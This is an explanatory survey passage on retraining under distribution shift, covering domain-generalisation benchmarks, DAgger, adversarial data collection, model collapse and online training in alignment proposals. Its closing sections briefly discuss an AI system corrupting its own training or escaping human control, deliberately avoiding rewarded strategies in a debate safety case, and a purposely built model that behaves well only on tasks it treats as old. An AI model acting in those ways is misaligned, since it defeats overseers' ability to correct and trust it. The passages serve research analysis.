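1. For the 30 per cent of images that the network classifies most confidently, find the regions that contributed most to the prediction. Keep those, and blend the rest with an image of the same class from another domain.
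2. For the least confident 30 per cent, blend the important regions with an image of another class, and give the result a temporary label of its own. This discourages the network from confusing the two classes.
3. Penalise changes in how similar the network finds each pair of images in a batch, at several layers. This is distillation applied to relationships between images instead of individual predictions.

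They held out each domain in turn. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, averaged over the training stages and the held-out domains.

| Collection | Domains | New data only | Plain replay | Replay and CORF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, 5 groups of classes | Seen | 29.2% | 48.3% | 51.5% |
| | Unseen | 19.0% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| DomainNet, 5 groups | Seen | 34.5% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
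| | Unseen | 22.9% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| PACS, 3 groups | Seen | 52.3% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| | Unseen | 37.1% | 40.4% | 49.7% |

CORF improved on plain replay in every row, by up to nine points. On Office-Home, however, replay itself accounted for far more of the improvement on the unseen domain than CORF did. Accuracy on the unseen domain partly reflects forgetting here, because a network that no longer recognises clocks won't recognise them in a new style either. Xie and colleagues report no separate forgetting score, so it is unclear how much of CORF's gain comes from better retention.

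Their two main settings were the ones that did best on PACS, using a score that includes the unseen domain, although nearby values did almost as well. The gains were also smaller with pretrained transformers whose main weights stayed frozen, a setup closer to how developers now build image classifiers.

### Learning from the new domain during use

Two related set-ups can look like tests on unseen domains. In continual test-time adaptation, the model updates itself on unlabelled data during use, as conditions keep changing. The tissue classifier might adjust to hospital six's stain from each day's images, without being told which show tumour. In continual model refinement, the model learns from its errors on a stream of OOD examples. Pathologists at hospital six would correct its mistakes, and the model would train on the corrections.

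Both could be useful to the operators. But a good result in either shows that the model adapts well once images arrive from hospital six, and is only weak evidence of its accuracy on the first day. Refinement also needs someone to notice the errors.

### Which claims survive

DomainBed showed that a specialised method's advantage can disappear when the baseline is well tuned. The relevant baselines here are plain replay and cumulative ERM, which trains jointly on all the data so far. The next table shows which studies included them and how those studies handled order and tuning.

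| Method | Plain replay | Joint training | Order varied | Unseen data used in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-DR | Yes | Yes | Yes, except on PACS | No unseen domain |
| Shape and texture training | Yes | No | No | Possibly, with little effect |
| Gradient alignment | Yes | No | Two orders, with different unseen sites | Unclear |
| Gradient alignment, generated scans | Generated images only | Yes | No | Unclear |
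| Domain transformation | No | No | Three random sequences | Unclear |
| CoDG-Net | No | ERM on its one training set | No sequence | Probably, for one setting |
| CORF | Yes | No | Held-out domain only | Possibly, for two settings |

None of these comparisons used equal compute for every method. Meta-DR and gradient alignment calculate several gradients per step, and CORF takes about 1.2 times as long to train (198 hours instead of 167 in one test). Plain replay might have closed part of the gap with the same extra time, since a simple baseline beat more elaborate methods when Prabhu and colleagues fixed the compute budget.

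The best-supported claim is that varying the style of training images helps. It reduced forgetting with and without replay, and improved accuracy on shifted images in separate studies with different methods. It would also be the easiest method to try on the tissue classifier.

The evidence that gradient alignment beats plain replay at an unseen site is weaker, but it is more relevant because the task stays the same while the hospital changes. Gradient alignment did better in both orders, though the evidence comes from few patients and the method required more computation. CORF outperformed replay on three image collections, but mainly when the networks were not pretrained.

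No study here establishes that a combined method prepares a model for an unseen domain better than retraining on the full archive. Only the work with generated scans tested this directly, and its method did better than full retraining in one comparison and worse in the other. Performance that close to full retraining would still be valuable to hospitals that can't keep old scans.

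## Retraining when the model influences the data it meets

So far, the tissue classifier's predictions have not affected the data it receives, which change because hospitals join and stains drift. This is no longer true once people act on the predictions. Suppose the hospitals use the classifier to select which images a pathologist examines, and label the rest healthy. If it misses tumours with an unusual shape, those images enter the archive with the wrong label, and retraining on the whole archive reinforces the mistake.

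A model's influence on its data can also be useful, because its mistakes show which examples the accumulated data lacks. Whether retraining then helps depends largely on who supplies the correct answers.

### How small errors compound

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying an expert. For example, a model that steers a car trains on views of the road paired with a human driver's steering. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so almost all the views are from there. When the model makes a small steering error, it causes a distribution shift, because the car's new view of the road is rare in the training data. The model is then more likely to make another error.

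Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how much damage this can do. Suppose a task takes T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the model disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. Then

model's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε.

T is squared because the model has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a car that leaves the road never returns. The expected number of steps off the road is then 4.9 in a 100-step drive and 18.8 in a 200-step drive, so doubling the length of the drive almost quadruples it. If the car always returned after one step, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

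### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the store and retrain on everything in it.
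5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation tests.

In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions in step 2. Otherwise a poor policy may fill the store with situations that a better one would never reach.

Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that *the policy itself* reaches, then

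policy's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε.

A good driver can usually correct a steering error within a few steps, so u stays small however long the drive is. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200. The extra cost now grows in proportion to T instead of T².

This still requires a policy with a low error in the situations it reaches itself. DAgger finds one by retraining on all the data collected so far. Under certain conditions, the average error of the successive policies, each measured in the situations it reaches, approaches ε(N), the error of the best single policy on all the data from N rounds. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so after enough rounds (a number roughly proportional to uT), DAgger produces a policy whose expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε(N) plus a constant.

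The experiments show why it matters which data developers accumulate. In a racing game, a policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track, and adding more laps by the human did not help. The laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and after 15 rounds it never did.

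In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy trained on its play often got stuck right next to an obstacle, and training on more of the expert's play again did not help. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck, and travelled an average of about 3,000 units in stages around 4,250 units long. Another method, in a version that switched entirely to a new policy each round, was unstable in this game but did well at recognising handwriting.

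### What the guarantee assumes

DAgger needs an expert who can label any situation the policy reaches. For the tissue classifier, pathologists would have to check some of the images it passed as healthy, as well as those it flagged. This would correct the faulty archive in the opening example, but it would take some of the time the classifier was meant to save.

The expert also has to be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

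The guarantee is also of little use if the aggregated data become too varied for any of the model's policies to fit well, because ε(N) is then high. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This assumption is reasonable for the linear models Ross and colleagues used, but the loss of a neural network does not have this shape.

Finally, the environment has to stay the same. The racing policies drove on the track where they had trained. The Mario stages were new, but they came from the same generator at the same difficulty. DAgger turns situations that were OOD for the first policy into training data for later ones, so it widens coverage but doesn't teach a policy to extrapolate. At hospital six, it could help only after the classifier was in use there and pathologists had begun to label images from that hospital.

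### Examples written to fool the model

Developers can also ask people to look for a model's mistakes. In dynamic adversarial data collection, workers write examples that fool the current model and other workers check the labels. The developers then retrain on everything collected so far, and the workers try to fool the updated model.

Several studies apply this to natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage implies a given statement. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that models became more robust over three rounds, and that training on the new data gave the best results of the time on existing benchmarks. The benefit therefore extended beyond adversarial examples, but these benchmarks were popular and had their own training sets, so high scores on them are weak evidence of performance on unseen domains.

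In a less encouraging study of question answering, Kaushik and colleagues found that one round of adversarial data improved accuracy only on adversarial tests. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested whether many rounds would give a different result. They ran 20 rounds on ten paragraphs, with three separate groups of workers. One group wrote statements without seeing a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, of which about 7,000 passed the label checks.

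The main test had nearly 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs, which researchers wrote without trying to fool a model. Training on ordinary examples gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds, but the benefit soon levelled off. By round 20, training on examples written to fool the updated model worked best, with 26 per cent fewer errors than training on ordinary examples. The best model reached 84.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent for people. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

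The adversarial data were also more varied and had fewer shortcuts. A model given the statement without the paragraph predicted the label correctly 75.4 per cent of the time on the ordinary data and 69.7 per cent of the time on the data written against the updated model.

None of this improved accuracy under distribution shift. Wallace and colleagues tested the final models on HANS, where the number of words two sentences share is a misleading clue, and on a part of the MNLI benchmark with kinds of text missing from its training set. All three did about as well as the model from before the first round. That model had already trained on three large NLI collections, so 7,000 statements about ten paragraphs may have been too few to change how it handled other text, and a study with thousands of paragraphs could have a different result.

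For the tissue classifier, the equivalent would be to have pathologists search for images it gets wrong. On this evidence, many rounds of searching should improve accuracy at the hospitals that supply the images, but might not help at hospital six.

### When a model trains on generated data

DAgger and adversarial collection both rely on people for the correct answers. Developers who train generative models on web data often have no such check, because some of the text and images come from earlier models. Training on this data can make models worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare cases disappear first, and later the output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data. Losing rare cases could be a particular problem for robustness, because it may leave a model less prepared for unusual conditions while barely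 changing its average accuracy.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, show that much depends on whether generated data replace the real data or accumulate alongside them. In their simplest case, a linear model learns from noisy real data and then generates labels, with fresh noise, for the next model. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n models

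error = first model's error × n.

If all the data accumulate, the error is instead

error = first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The new batch in round n is only 1/n of the archive, so its noise moves the estimate 1/n as far as it would if the model trained on that batch alone. Each round therefore adds 1/n² times the first model's squared error, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column is for models that train only on the latest model's output, but with as much data as the accumulated archive would hold.

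| Number of models | Replace, fixed amount | Replace, growing amount | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation therefore limits the damage mainly by keeping the old data, since more generated data alone does not stop the error from growing. Even with accumulation, the error never falls below the first model's, because the generated data contain no new information about the world.

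Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then trained new models on stories written by the previous ones. The error on real stories rose when the generated stories replaced the originals, and stayed level or fell when the generated stories were added to the existing data. The later models in the accumulating series also trained for more steps. Accumulating data also kept the error roughly constant for a model that generates the shapes of molecules.

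Accumulating data worked less well for an image generator trained on faces. The error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention earlier work in which a different generator, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated quickly even though the data accumulated.

Theory also gives accumulation only qualified support. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study models fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable. They prove that, under standard smoothness conditions and with enough samples in each round, accumulation keeps the model close to the truth even as the real data become a tiny share of the archive. The required number of samples per round grows only slowly with the number of rounds.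 They also construct families of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second is likely to be poor, even though the archive still contains all the original data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over rounds of retraining: finite samples, limits on what the model can represent, and imperfect training. The positive results above mainly concern error from finite samples, because they assume that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds a good fit. The other two sources may explain why the face generator still got worse.

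### Adding fresh real data

In practice, each new collection of web data mixes real and generated material, and developers often can't tell them apart. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyses this case for a Gaussian distribution, estimating its mean and spread after every batch from all the data accumulated so far.

Suppose all batches are the same size and a share α of each new one is generated. The generated examples centre on the current estimate of the mean, so on average only the real examples move that estimate towards the true value. Batch t makes up about 1/t of the archive, so it removes about (1 − α)/t of the remaining error. These fractions add up to infinity for any α below 1, so the error tends to zero. This holds even if the real share also shrinks towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough.

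This can take a long time, though. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/t, as fast as with real data alone. If more than half is generated, it falls in proportion to 1/t^(2(1 − α)), where α is the generated fraction. Halving the squared error then requires an archive four times as large if three quarters of each batch is generated, and 32 times as large if nine tenths is. Filtering out generated data is therefore worthwhile even when collapse is avoidable.

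*Context Collapse* describes a result that seems to conflict with this. In a regression problem, as little as 0.1 per cent generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. But Barzilai and Shamir explain that this analysis covers only one round and takes the generated labels from a source that differs from the truth. As in the earlier classification-threshold example, a fixed share of biased data leaves an error that more data cannot remove. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the generated data become more accurate as the model does, so they do not leave such an error.

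The risk for developers depends on whether their generator improves with each round. One that does may do little lasting harm if real data keep arriving, but one with a persistent flaw keeps adding the same error.

### Generated replay

Generated replay is closer to replacing data than to accumulating it, because once the original images are gone, the generator is retrained on its own imitations of earlier hospitals' images.

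In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (December 2025) trained two kinds of image generator on photographs of 102 types of flower, then retrained each one repeatedly on its own output alone. By one standard measure, the generated images eventually differed from the original photographs as much as an unrelated image collection did. The labels deteriorated faster than the images. Within a few rounds, a classifier trained on the generated images did little better than guessing on real flowers.

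This test is harsher than most uses of generated replay, which mix in real data from new tasks, so Zverev and colleagues also examined two published replay methods. One of them was trained on five groups of photographed objects in turn. From the first stage onwards, a simple linear test on the classifier's representations could distinguish real images from generated ones at least 99.9 per cent of the time, which means the classifier was in effect treating the replayed images as a separate domain.

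A separate domain does not always mean low accuracy. In the prostate experiments, replaying generated scans worked about as well as replaying stored ones, but there were only five training sites. The flower results suggest that a longer sequence could be riskier if each generator learns from the previous one's output. Keeping a frozen generator for each hospital would avoid this repeated copying, but it would take more storage and preserve any flaws in the original generator.

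### Training on recent deployment data

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, have proposed continual retraining as a response to distribution shift. In *low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano describes developers who keep collecting the decisions a system faces in use and training it on them with a good objective. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but further training should correct it. Total harm stays small if no small group of decisions matters much.

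This proposal doesn't require high values in the accuracy matrix for unseen domains. The model can do badly on the next period's data at first, as long as its mistakes do little harm and retraining is quick.

Suppose one decision can do at most ρ units of harm, and the system makes k decisions before developers can retrain it on the latest data. Christiano's goal is for the total shortfall over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than

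ρ × k × √T.

The average shortfall per decision then falls in proportion to 1/√T. Ignoring constant factors, it would be 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million if ρ = 1 and k = 100. But if a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be so large that the bound would allow a catastrophe.

The argument compares the system with an aligned one at each decision and adds up the differences. With a perfect objective and a convex loss, standard results for gradient descent limit this sum. These results come from the same online learning theory as DAgger's guarantee, and neither covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for neural networks in practice but does not prove it. The loss of plasticity in long training sequences is a reason for caution, since the argument holds only if the model can keep adapting.

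The proposal also assumes that the system cannot quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of human control. Christiano warns that even when every decision is low-stakes, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build online training into a detailed safety argument. Their hypothetical system does AI research inside a company. It learns through debates in which one AI system points out flaws in another's answers and a human judges the result. The argument has four claims:

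- training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies
- a system at that point makes mistakes in only a small share of cases
- continued training in use keeps the error rate below a set limit
- errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues limit what the system can do. One copy answers questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and the developers then reset the data centre. The argument also requires reliable human judgements and evidence that the system is not deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. Buhl and colleagues do not think developers can yet make a strong case of this kind.

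### Rules that agree on the past and differ later

Regular updates help with future data only if what the model learns from recent tasks carries over to later ones. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (July 2026), Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues show that it may not. They deliberately built a small language model that combined several policies, which behaved alike on tasks from earlier years but differently on tasks from later ones. Each round of training improved the model on the year it covered, but not on the final year, which was never in training.

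The reason is the same one that limits the diversity premise. If two policies give the same answers for every recorded year, we cannot tell from those years which one will work in the next.

The demonstration shows that such a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. The researchers put the policies into the model themselves, marked the year explicitly in every task, and used simple questions. They call the set-up artificial and do not claim that ordinary training produces the same mixture. They were partly motivated by the possibility of a model that behaves well only on tasks it recognises as older than its latest training data, but they note that similar failures could occur in models with no such strategy.

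Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that developers reduce the clues about dates in the tasks they give to models if these failures prove likely in practice. Developers could also test each model on the newest tasks before training on them. This would make it easy to spot a model that improved on every past year but started each new one equally badly, although only after the new tasks had arrived.
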